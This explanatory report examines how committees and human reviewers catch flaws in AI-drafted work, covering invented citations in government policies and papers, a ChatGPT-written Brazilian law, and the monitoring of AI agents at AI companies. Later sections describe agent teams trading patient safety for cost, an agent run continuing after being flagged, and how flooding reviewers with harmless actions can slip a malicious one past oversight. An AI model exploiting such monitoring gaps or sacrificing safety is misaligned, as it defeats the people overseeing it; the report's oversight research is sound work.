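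*Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post critical of the board, asks what one invented reference implies about the rest of a paper. That question matters less for measuring scrutiny, because NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag invented references, and these got through regardless of where they came from. But a reviewer may have spent hours on the proofs and never looked at the bibliography, so an invented reference is direct evidence only about whether reviewers checked the references.

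GPTZero's figures can't give a stop rate either, because the company scanned only accepted papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions and accepted about a quarter. If 1.1% of all submissions had an invented citation, reviewers stopped those papers no more often than others. If 5% did, reviewers stopped about 95% of them.

### Two policies with invented sources

In October 2024 Alaska's state board of education adopted a resolution on restricting cellphones in schools. An education department spokesman had written the draft, and the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, then used a generative AI tool to look for more sources for it. The version on the department's website before the meeting had six citations, four of them to studies that did not exist (Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024)). Someone who checked two of the six at random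 would have had a 14 in 15 chance of finding at least one fake.

Bishop said she noticed the error before the meeting and sent board members correct citations. But the corrected document, which she said was the one they voted on, still mentioned an invented 2019 study as evidence that phone restrictions reduced stress and improved academic results. The new citation for that claim led to a real mental health study that did not look at academic results and found no direct correlation between phone use and depression or loneliness. The department replaced the online version only after reporters asked about the sources. The day before the resolution came up, the board heard a presentation on generative AI in education, according to a press release from the Alaska Department of Education and Early Development (2024).

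An auditor who relied on the original web page would blame the board for missing four invented studies, even though its members may have voted on a version with only one left. The remaining invented study is evidence that nobody checked the corrected document properly. It is weaker evidence that the decision was wrong, because the resolution told the department to write a model policy and the board might well have passed it with accurate sources.

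On 25 March and 1 April 2026, South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy that cited fictitious sources, and the government published it for comment on 10 April (Nozulela (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). The news outlet News24 then discovered the fictitious sources, as ITWeb reported. At least six of the 67 references were fabricated, according to SA Accounting Academy's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026). On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy, saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). He thought the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification (Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026)).

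Ministers can't be expected to look up 67 references, but an official could have checked some of them. Six of the 67 were fake, so a random check of ten would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one. Checking 20 would have raised the chance to 89% and taken 40 minutes, at two minutes per reference.

### What the marker misses

A proposal with perfect references can still be wrong. Checking citations would not have revealed the missing zoning district in Kingsland's ordinance. A real source may also fail to support the claim attached to it, as in Alaska. The share of approved proposals with an invented citation for something that matters to the decision is therefore a minimum for the share with serious flaws.

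The marker will also become less useful as more organisations check references automatically. Goldman reports that the International Conference on Learning Representations has already hired GPTZero to do this during peer review. If invented citations then disappear from a committee's approved proposals, the software may be the reason, and members may be reading the rest no more carefully than before.

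An auditor could test how well an invented citation predicts other flaws by having a panel fully review 20 proposals that contain one and 20 similar proposals that do not. The auditor would have to correct the references first so that the panel could not tell the two groups apart.

### A law drafted by ChatGPT

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law that stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. All 36 members supported it. After it took effect, councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a 49-word prompt. He had kept this from his colleagues, and said that if he had told them, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote" (Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*).

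The case shows that councillors can approve a proposal without knowing that AI wrote it. It does not show that they failed to scrutinise the proposal, because the news reports on the law do not identify a serious flaw that the councillors should have found. Rosário's remark suggests that the council might have dropped the proposal if it had known that AI wrote it, but rejecting a proposal because of its author would not have been scrutiny either.

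There is also evidence that the council's drafting staff read the draft. A document on the website of Porto Alegre's city council, the Câmara de Vereadores, shows ChatGPT's text beside the staff's version. Rosário's office submitted the chatbot's output unchanged on 7 June 2023. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), the staff noticed that the written justification broke off in mid-sentence, which Rosário had missed until they warned him. They then turned most of the eight articles into an amendment to a 1987 law and deleted one that let the water department issue further rules.

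These changes are good evidence of a careful legal edit, but they do not show whether anyone examined the policy. ChatGPT had added a rule that Rosário had not asked for but liked and kept. If the department takes more than 30 days to replace a stolen meter, the customer pays nothing for the period without one. The law also lets the department charge customers whose negligence led to the theft, without defining what security measures are adequate. An audit panel could ask whether the council knew what the first rule would cost and how the department would apply the second. The panel should read the law alongside other laws from the same year, without knowing which one ChatGPT wrote.

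### Recording when each flaw came to light

An audit can also record when somebody first noticed each flaw. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a continuing version of this for companies that develop AI, called "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company would randomly sample work its AI systems had produced, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI had helped.

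The company would then log any defects, such as bugs, security vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. For each one, it would record the severity and whether it was found during review, after review but before the work went into use, or once the work was in use. The results would show the share of outputs with defects and the time until discovery for each level of severity.

Suppose a company finds 50 defects in a year's work: 30 during review, 12 between review and use, and eight later. Review caught 60% of the known defects. The true figure cannot be higher, because any defect still unfound also got past the reviewers.

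Chan and colleagues offer no results yet, and they rate this metric as the most laborious of those they suggest companies use to track oversight. People disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and "review" may mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, depending on the company. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI ones. Companies probably give riskier work more attention, so heavily reviewed work could have more defects than lightly reviewed work even if the extra review helped. Randomly assigning some items to light or heavy review would allow a fair comparison.

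A committee could keep a similar log by noting whether each flaw came to light before the vote, between the vote and the proposal taking effect, or afterwards. In South Africa, the flaws came to light after cabinet approval but before the policy was final. In Alaska, Bishop says she noticed the false citations before the vote, but reporters found a remnant after it. Newer proposals will tend to look better in such a log because people have had less time to find their flaws. To compare years fairly, the committee should count only flaws found within a fixed period after the vote, such as six months.

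## Why a committee may catch less than its members

A planted flaw or an audit can show that a committee approved a bad proposal, but the result alone does not explain how the flaw got through. To stop a proposal because of a flaw, a committee needs at least one member to notice the flaw and raise it, and enough of the others to agree that it matters. In the street lamp example, two members noted the missing fitting cost and one raised it, but the chair put it off, so teaching members to read budgets more carefully would not have changed that vote.

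The stop rate is therefore roughly

(share of flaws someone notices) × (share of those someone raises) × (share of those the committee acts on).

Suppose the members of a five-person committee between them notice 83% of flaws, raise 60% of the ones they notice, and persuade the committee to act on half of the ones they raise. The catch rate is 50% and the stop rate 25%. If each member notices 30% of flaws when reading alone, the committee stops fewer flawed proposals than any one member would by deciding alone and acting on whatever they noticed. (The formula leaves out flawed proposals that the committee sends back for some unrelated reason.)

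### How much five readers add

The 83% figure depends on the five members noticing flaws independently of each other. Each misses 70% of flaws, so the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.7^5, or 17%. If they all notice the same flaws, the committee notices only 30%, the same as one member alone.

Most committees probably fall somewhere in between, partly because some flaws are easier to spot than others. If each member has a 55% chance of noticing an easy flaw and a 5% chance of noticing a hard one, and half the flaws are easy, each member still notices 30% of the flaws on average, but together they notice only 60%.

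A shared summary has a similar effect. Suppose all five members read an AI-written summary instead of the paper, and half the paper's flaws cannot be detected from it. The summary is short, so each member notices 60% of the rest, which is again 30% of the total. Together they notice 49% of all the flaws, and adding more members who read the same summary cannot raise this above 50%.

| What the five members do | Each notices | At least one notices | Equivalent number of independent readers |
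|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paper, notice flaws independently | 30% | 83% | 5 |
| Read the paper, half the flaws easy and half hard | 30% | 60% | 2.6 |
| Four read the summary, one reads the paper | 30% | 64% | 2.9 |
| All read the same summary | 30% | 49% | 1.9 |
| All notice the same flaws | 30% | 30% | 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent readers who would notice as many flaws as the group. If each member notices a share p of flaws and the group notices a share u, this number is log(1 − u) ÷ log(1 − p). Testing members one at a time would give the same 30% in every row, so a tester has to compare which flaws each member found. The table also shows that one person who goes back to the full paper can help the group notice many more flaws, even if that person is no better at finding them than the others.

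### How AI can make members alike

Committee members read the same papers, but they used to prepare in different ways. One might skip to the budget, while another phoned the department. If they all ask a chatbot for a summary and a list of concerns instead, their preparation may differ much less. If a similar system wrote the draft, they can also miss the same problems it missed, which would raise the coincident-failure ratio.

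Surveys suggest that many directors already prepare with AI, though the best-known figures come from companies that sell software to boards and so have an interest in high numbers. OnBoard's 2025 survey of over 500 board professionals found that 69% had used AI for board work in the previous six months, most often ChatGPT, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website on AI governance. "Board professionals" may include staff who are not directors. A survey of US public company directors by Diligent's research institute and the magazine Corporate Board Member found that 50% used generative AI to prepare for meetings. Only 22% of boards had a formal policy on AI governance or ethics.

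Other research makes AI sound much rarer. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, cites a Canadian study in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of regular strategy deliberations. These findings can all be true, because a director can use a chatbot the night before a meeting without the board discussing it. That private use matters more to the independence of members' judgements than whether the board discusses AI.

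The Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* concerned Star Entertainment, a casino company whose board papers were often very long and arrived at short notice. In March 2026, Justice Michael Lee described how directors cope with such papers by reading what looks central, scanning what seems material and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. Directors who all work this way depend on the same person's choice of what to highlight.

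The judge rejected the non-executive directors' argument that nobody could reasonably expect them to read the papers in full. He saw nothing wrong in principle with getting help from AI, but Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* quotes him as warning against a "quiet normalisation of private reliance by them upon computer-generated distillations" without an agreed policy. He also wanted boards to be open about how managers condense information when they prepare a pack. According to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), he thought directors should receive papers they can digest without an AI summary.

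The court's remarks on AI did not decide the case, because the outcome did not depend on whether a director had used it. The court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, but it cleared all seven non-executive directors, and the regulator did not appeal that part of the decision (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026). Australian law lets directors rely on managers unless something should have made them suspicious. A board can therefore meet its legal duty without examining a proposal closely enough to stop a flawed one.

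The judge was still uneasy about what the board had done. He wrote that the minutes showed little sustained scrutiny, with one notable exception, when a director questioned how the company assessed gamblers' credit. The minutes can't show whether the other directors noticed nothing or had doubts but didn't voice them.

Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, describes a smaller Australian case in which two director-shareholders asked ChatGPT, rather than a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT cited a clause that the company's constitution did not contain, and the court found that the two had acted oppressively. Involving a second director gave little protection when both relied on the same advice.

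### Finding the step that failed

The scoring sheet for planted flaws already covers all three steps, but its record of who noticed a flaw is reliable only if members write down their concerns separately before the meeting. The clerk can keep these lists sealed until after the vote. Members should also say whether they read the full paper or a summary, and which AI tool they used.

Here are three invented committees, each tested with 20 planted flaws:

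| Committee | Noted by at least one member | Raised at the meeting | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 14 | 13 | 5 |

All three committees stop 25% of flawed proposals, but they need different remedies. Committee A rarely notices flaws, so it needs more expertise, more time or members who read different things. Committee B's members notice many flaws but don't mention them, so its chair could read the lists aloud at the start of each item. Committee C's members raise objections but the committee approves the proposals anyway, so it might require a written answer to every objection before a vote.

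The lists also show how far the members tend to notice the same flaws. If each of the five members of committee A noted four of the 20 flaws, five independent readers with the same detection rate would together have noted about 13. The members together noted six, about as many as 1.6 independent readers would. The tester can then check whether the members who missed the same flaws had used the same summary.

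Even with 20 tests, the 95% interval for the share noted is about 12% to 54% for committee A and 46% to 88% for each of the other two. With only four or five tests, the lists can help explain individual failures but can't show a committee's usual weak point.

Asking members to list their objections also changes what the test measures. A member who has put an objection in writing may feel obliged to raise it, and may read more carefully. The tester could collect lists for a random half of the test papers and compare the stop rates. If the committee stops 50% of the flaws with lists and 25% without, the lists are a useful reform, but results obtained with them overstate how many flaws the committee stops in ordinary meetings.

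Some flaws will appear in the minutes but on no member's list, because discussion can reveal problems that no one saw alone. The tester should count these separately, since they are the best evidence that discussing the paper as a group adds something to reading it individually.

### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can also have a flaw in front of it that no member can see until they combine what they know. Suppose a library plans to open until midnight. One member knows that late opening requires two security guards, and another knows that the security contract ends at ten. Neither fact is alarming alone, so neither member would list a concern.

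In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave group members different sets of facts about candidates for student office. Some facts went to everyone, and others to only one member. The groups tended to discuss what everyone already knew, and often failed to choose the candidate who looked best when all the facts were combined.

A committee may catch less than its members partly because facts known to everyone are more likely to come up than facts known to one person. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all five has an 83% chance of coming up, while a fact known to one has a 30% chance. Two facts that are each known to only one member have a 9% chance of both coming up. An AI-written paper could widen the gap by giving everyone the same facts to discuss and leaving out what the water superintendent or the zoning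 officer knows.

A committee can ask each member to list the paper's flaws and any relevant facts it omits. To check whether this works, a tester could give each of the two library facts to a different member of a practice panel and see whether the panel puts them together.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses an AI facilitator to give this kind of help to groups choosing between applicants. In one of its roles, the facilitator identifies the group's current favourite and argues for a rival in at most 75 words. Its instructions forbid it to reveal which facts are private. It can use only attributes the group has already discussed, so it may get people to reconsider those but can't supply a fact that a member has kept back.

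### Groups that receive AI advice

One experiment found that discussion made people less sceptical of an AI system. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of up to three people, all recruited online. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts have used. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

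Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy was not significantly different from that of individuals. The algorithm was right on only 57% of the profiles the researchers had prepared, so if groups followed it more often, new errors would nearly offset the extra correct answers. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled it.

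Two behaviours in the chat logs may explain the extra deference. Some people started from the algorithm's prediction when making their own, and some groups used it to break ties between members. A committee could do the same with an AI-generated proposal, treating the draft as the neutral position and expecting anyone who objects to prove their case.

Chiang and colleagues also found that groups whose members judged cases differently relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate. Variety among members may reduce deference without helping them tell good advice from bad. A committee that recruits more varied members should therefore check its false-rejection rate as well as its stop rate.

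The experiment is closer to committee work than most studies of automation bias, because participants had to reach a joint decision. But they were strangers assessing eight facts about a defendant for a small payment. They had no working relationships to protect and did not have to read a 40-page paper.

Pre-commitment, or recording a judgement before seeing the AI system's, may limit this deference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice with collecting human and AI judgements separately and using a tiebreaker when they differ. Collecting them separately generally did better, but in the paper's mathematical model, giving advice could do better if people and the AI system were both moderately accurate and people had even a modest ability to tell when the advice was wrong. A committee reviewing an AI-written ordinance can't keep its judgement fully separate from the AI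 system's, because it has to judge the AI system's draft.

### Assigned dissent and real dissent

Many organisations try to prevent easy agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this job to a chatbot. They put 350 people into 120 groups to make the same kind of predictions about defendants. Each member first made a private prediction, then saw an AI model's recommendation and discussed the case with the others before the group decided by majority.

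Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 challenged either the AI model's recommendation or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied to members throughout the discussion.

Only the version that kept challenging the AI model significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269). For a right-or-wrong answer, a standard deviation is at most about 50 percentage points, so the improvement was probably no more than about seven points. This is weak evidence, because the study tested four versions and the interval only just excludes zero. Accuracy also improved mainly for the kinds of defendant the AI model had seen in training, and not for those on whom the model was least accurate.

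People in the most accurate groups gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings. So a committee that kept a devil's advocate only if members liked it might drop the version that worked. Today's chatbots argue far better than GPT-3.5, which could make them more useful critics but could also help them talk a committee out of a correct decision.

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues raised a more basic objection, having found that role-played dissent worked less well than sincere dissent. Chiang and colleagues cite this work and note that people playing devil's advocate may argue unpersuasively and worry about their standing in the group. But they also cite studies in which devil's advocates led groups to re-examine their assumptions and make better decisions.

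The advocate's sincerity probably matters more when the flaw is a matter of judgement than when colleagues can check it. If the advocate points to the line in the supplier's quote that adds $132 a lamp, it makes no difference whether they wanted the project to fail. But if they object that a city should not risk its emergency reserve, colleagues may give the objection less weight when they know the advocate was required to object.

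They would have good reason to. Suppose 20% of proposals are flawed, and a sincere member objects to 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. An objection from that member raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 60% (0.12 ÷ 0.20). An objection from an advocate who must object to everything leaves the chance at 20% until somebody checks the argument.

Real dissent is also hard on the people who voice it, especially junior members. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member said it made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought the group would save energy by deciding without AI if the outcome was going to be the same.

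*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways of using AI to support a lone dissenter. In one, the AI system produced its own counterarguments to the majority. In the other, the dissenter could also send it arguments privately, which it included in its messages without attribution. The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere, but passing on the dissenter's views anonymously often made people feel less safe and less satisfied.

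Sealed lists let a committee hear sincere dissent without assigning anyone to argue against the proposal. If two members have already written that the cost looks wrong, the chair can ask them to speak first, which gives them permission to voice their objection. An appointed devil's advocate is more useful when every list is blank.

### Giving one member responsibility

Even members who notice a flaw may each wait for someone else to mention it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose a member who alone notices a flaw raises it 60% of the time. If two members notice it and each still speaks up 60% of the time, the chance that at least one raises it is 84%. But if each expects the other to do it and speaks up only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 51%, which is lower than if only one had noticed.

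In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of AI agents. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

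Teams built less safe programs than single agents, though the gap varied greatly between models. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams running Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety.

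Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, worked better. It was effective on three of the five models and gave uneven results on the other two. Combining a safety lead with written safety requirements was the most reliable arrangement.

Srinivasan and colleagues then checked whether diffusion of responsibility could explain the results. An AI model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. The researchers estimated how much of each gain remained after accounting for those three behaviours:

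| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught over an ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Written safety requirements | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and written requirements | 32 points | 12 points |

For the single agent, testing and finding harm accounted for about seven of the 24 points, and trying to fix it accounted for another 13. So the teams seem to have lost more by failing to act on problems than by failing to find them, as in committee B or C. The split depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the behaviours. The AI model that labelled the records also had information about how each program had performed, which could have biased it as hindsight biases an audit panel, although it had to quote evidence for each label.

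In a second task, building a news recommender, the combined arrangement was again the most reliable, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

The result may not carry over to people, for several reasons. Developers train AI agents to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to write one module may leave the rest alone, whereas a council member has a duty to consider the whole ordinance. The safety lead could repair the program directly, but a committee member has to win a vote. People also have friendships and careers to protect, and a member with a title still risks harming them by annoying the chair. A team of copies of one model probably has more blind spots in common than seven people do.

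Naming a lead might also make the other members read less carefully. Suppose a committee makes one of its five members responsible for finding flaws in a paper. That member's chance of noticing a flaw rises from 30% to 60%, but the chance for each of the other four falls from 30% to 10%. Together they now notice 74% of flaws instead of 83%. If the lead's duty to speak raises the share of noticed flaws that are mentioned at the meeting from 60% to 90%, the catch rate still improves, from 50% to 66%. A committee can find out whether this happens by naming a lead for a random half of its test papers and comparing the private lists, minutes and votes between the two halves.

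## Keeping watch on oversight as more work passes to AI

A test of a committee's scrutiny reflects the committee's workload at the time. AI can increase that workload within months, because departments can draft many more proposals while members have no more time to read them. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. An organisation has to repeat several measures on a schedule and compare the results to see whether the gap is widening.

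### One committee over four quarters

Suppose each member of a committee has 25 hours a quarter to read AI-drafted proposals of about 5,000 words each. Every quarter, a tester adds five proposals with planted flaws, and the committee rejects any proposal in which it finds one of those flaws.

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine proposals | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
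| Test papers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Approval rate, genuine proposals | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Minutes per paper for each member | 60 | 33 | 23 | 18 |
| Planted flaws caught | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The approval rate stays at 95% throughout, although the results get much worse. Suppose 5% of the genuine proposals have a serious flaw and the committee stops them as often as it catches planted flaws. It would approve about 0.2 flawed proposals in the first quarter. In the fourth quarter it would approve about three of the four it received, and most of its rejections would be of sound proposals. If it still rejected only 1% of sound proposals, the approval rate could stay at 95% only if the share of flawed proposals had risen to about 21%, and the committee would approve 13 or 14 of those.

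The workload gives the earliest warning. At 238 words a minute, a member needs 21 minutes to read a paper. If checking its main figures and sources takes another 20, a full review takes 41 minutes, and 25 hours is enough for 36 papers. The clerk could have known before the second quarter began that 45 papers were too many. Minutes per paper fell during that quarter, but the catch rate did not fall until the third.

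If all the members started relying on the same AI summary, they might catch a smaller share of the errors in proposals while the portal still showed normal review times. An organisation that tracked only review time would miss this.

### Telling drift from chance

A drop from four catches to three could easily be luck. Factories have long used control charts to decide when a change in a measurement needs investigating. Each chart has a centre line at the average for a period when the process was stable, and limits three standard deviations above and below it. Variation within the limits is considered ordinary, so only a point outside them is a reason to look for a cause.

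Suppose that before departments began using AI, quarterly review times averaged 62 minutes per paper with a standard deviation of six. The limits are then 44 and 80 minutes. The first quarter's 60 minutes is within them, but the second quarter's 33 is far below the lower limit.

For a catch rate p measured with n tests, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With a usual catch rate of 80% and five tests a quarter, the standard deviation is 18 percentage points, so the lower limit, three standard deviations below the usual rate, is 26%. The third quarter's 60% is well above that limit. A committee that had not changed would catch three or fewer of five about 26% of the time. It would catch one or none only 0.7% of the time, so the fourth quarter's score is good evidence that the catch rate has fallen.

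A slow decline can stay inside the limits for a long time. If the committee caught three of five in every quarter of a year, no single score would look alarming. But the year's total would be 12 of 20, and a committee that catches 80% on average would do that badly only about 3% of the time. A running total is therefore worth charting as well.

The baseline should come from a fixed earlier period. If the tester recalculated it from the four quarters in the table, the average would be 60% and the lower limit would fall below zero, so even a score of zero would not set off the alarm. The older baseline may also be wrong. If the committee's usual rate was really 60%, it would catch one or none in five about 9% of the time.

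Narrower limits give earlier warnings but more false alarms. If an organisation charts five independent indicators every quarter and their variation follows a normal distribution, limits at three standard deviations produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of years, and limits at two standard deviations in about 61%. The organisation could look more closely when an indicator crosses the inner limits and act when it crosses the outer ones.

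### Deciding the response beforehand

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions and specific failure thresholds at which an organisation stops or reverses a deployment. A committee could adopt rules like these:

| Signal | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| Expected papers need more hours than members have | The chair adds hours or postpones the least urgent papers before the quarter starts |
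| Review time falls below its lower limit | The clerk asks members how they read the papers, and the tester plants five more flaws within a month |
| Members catch two of five planted flaws | The tester repeats the test with new flaws |
| Members catch one or none | The committee stops approving high-stakes AI drafts until it passes a retest, and outside reviewers audit a sample of the quarter's approvals |

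Agreeing on these rules early matters because a committee can find a plausible excuse for almost any bad score, such as that the flaws were unusually hard to spot, two members were ill, or the budget was due. If the committee decides what a score means only after seeing it, members who want to keep approving proposals will probably find a reason to do so.

### When reviewing more stops less

The invented committee reviewed everything it received. It might have stopped more flawed proposals by reviewing fewer, because each extra paper took time from the others. Suppose eight of the 80 genuine proposals in the fourth quarter are flawed, and take the catch rates in the first table as exact. Ignoring the test papers, the committee could have spent its 25 hours per member in any of these ways:

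| Papers reviewed, chosen at random | Minutes each | Catch rate | Flawed papers among them | Flawed papers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 80% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 45 | 33 | 80% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 65 | 23 | 60% | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 19 | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 |

Reviewing 65 papers stops more than twice as many flawed ones as reviewing all 80. Reviewing fewer papers stops more flawed ones only when the catch rate falls faster than the time spent on each paper. If halving the time also halved the catch rate, a sample and a full review would stop the same number. The committee also has to decide what to do with the other 15 papers. Approving them unread is dangerous if one of them moves the city's emergency reserve, so the committee should choose which papers to review by their stakes rather than at random.

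Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the same problem for people who approve the actions of AI agents. Software gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first C actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

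Turan ran this on 125 actions that he had labelled by hand, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. Referring too few let dangerous actions through unreviewed, while referring too many wore out the reviewer:

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
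| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan did not test the model on people. He chose the fatigue curve himself and acknowledges that the result follows from it. In the model, two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, far more than a reviewer would normally see, and the reviewer never rests. Committee members recover between meetings, so the best share to send them could be very different. The model does show that sending everything to a person is safe only if that person stays attentive.

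Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With C at 25, a policy that referred 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time once there were 50 harmless ones. A policy that referred 26% stopped it every time until there were about 100 harmless ones, but failed after that. A council could face something similar if a department, deliberately or not, submitted a contentious contract in the same week as 60 routine renewals. Limiting how many papers can go on one agenda would help.

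### Seven conditions and how to check them

Time is only one of the things reviewers need. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human oversight and gives at least one indicator for each. He wrote them for software security, so the last column adapts them to a committee:

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | A committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted faults without help | Members review a test paper without AI twice a year |
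| Time | Review time against the time available, and length of the queue | Minutes per paper and papers waiting |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Whether the pack included the sources and quotes behind the draft |
| Judgement first | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the machine's, and how often the two disagree | Lists of requirements dated before the draft went out |
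| Vigilance | Catch rate over time, and overrides compared with the machine's error rate | Planted flaws caught, and rejections compared with the flaw rate from an audit |
| Independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | Whether any member works for the official who submitted the paper |
| Power to halt | Time taken to halt the system in a drill | Days needed to suspend a policy after approval |

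A committee's power to suspend a policy is easy to overlook, because its work seems to end with the vote. Finding a flaw the day after the vote does little good if suspending the policy takes a month. A drill could track a mock suspension order from the clerk to the staff who would have to act on it, and record where it is delayed.

Ghanem argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its work. This judgement is fair over hundreds of decisions but too harsh over a few. If 5% of proposals are flawed, about 36% of batches of 20 will contain no flawed proposals, and a perfect committee would approve everything in them. Ghanem reports no trial of the seven conditions, so nobody can yet say which matters most.

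### AI companies as the furthest case

The companies that build AI systems have gone furthest in handing work to them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Campbell (2026) reported the company's figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that AI agents complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, correct and approve. A November report by Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research gives the share as under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured.

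About 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time in August, far too many for people to watch. Automated monitors read the transcripts, or records of what the agents did, and flag about 100,000 a week as potentially harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people review about 50, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review at most 0.0001% of all transcripts, though Anthropic does not publish the total and the figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

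Reviewing such a small share may be enough if most flags are false alarms and the filter picks out the 50 transcripts that matter. But if 200 of the flagged transcripts in a week were serious, reviewers would see at most a quarter of them, even with a perfect filter.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the filter and the reviewers work, because no company has published a test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and human review. They add that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

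### What Apollo proposes to measure

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Testing the whole chain matters because the monitors and the people can each score well even when the filter between them removes most of the flagged flaws. Suppose a tester plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, the filter passes 30 of those to people, and people recognise 24. The monitors would score 90% and the people 80%, yet 76 of the 100 flaws would get through.

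Another measure is the time between an agent's action and the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues also consider a sudden surge of 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week. Reviewers could presumably speed up in an emergency, but they might miss more.

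The measure closest to a committee's work concerns decisions that a company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the monitoring of agents. The company would publish a list of these decisions. A tester would then submit flawed proposals from AI agents and report the share that staff override. The company would also describe any case in which an agent made one of these decisions itself. Anthropic has no such list. It has said it is considering human approval of "certain decisions" but has not named them.

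The override share is a stop rate, so the company should also report how often managers refuse sound proposals. Executives may make only a few such decisions a year, which would make the result as uncertain as any score from a handful of tests. Pistillo and colleagues accept that no single measure is reliable and that people who suspect they are being tested may do better than usual.

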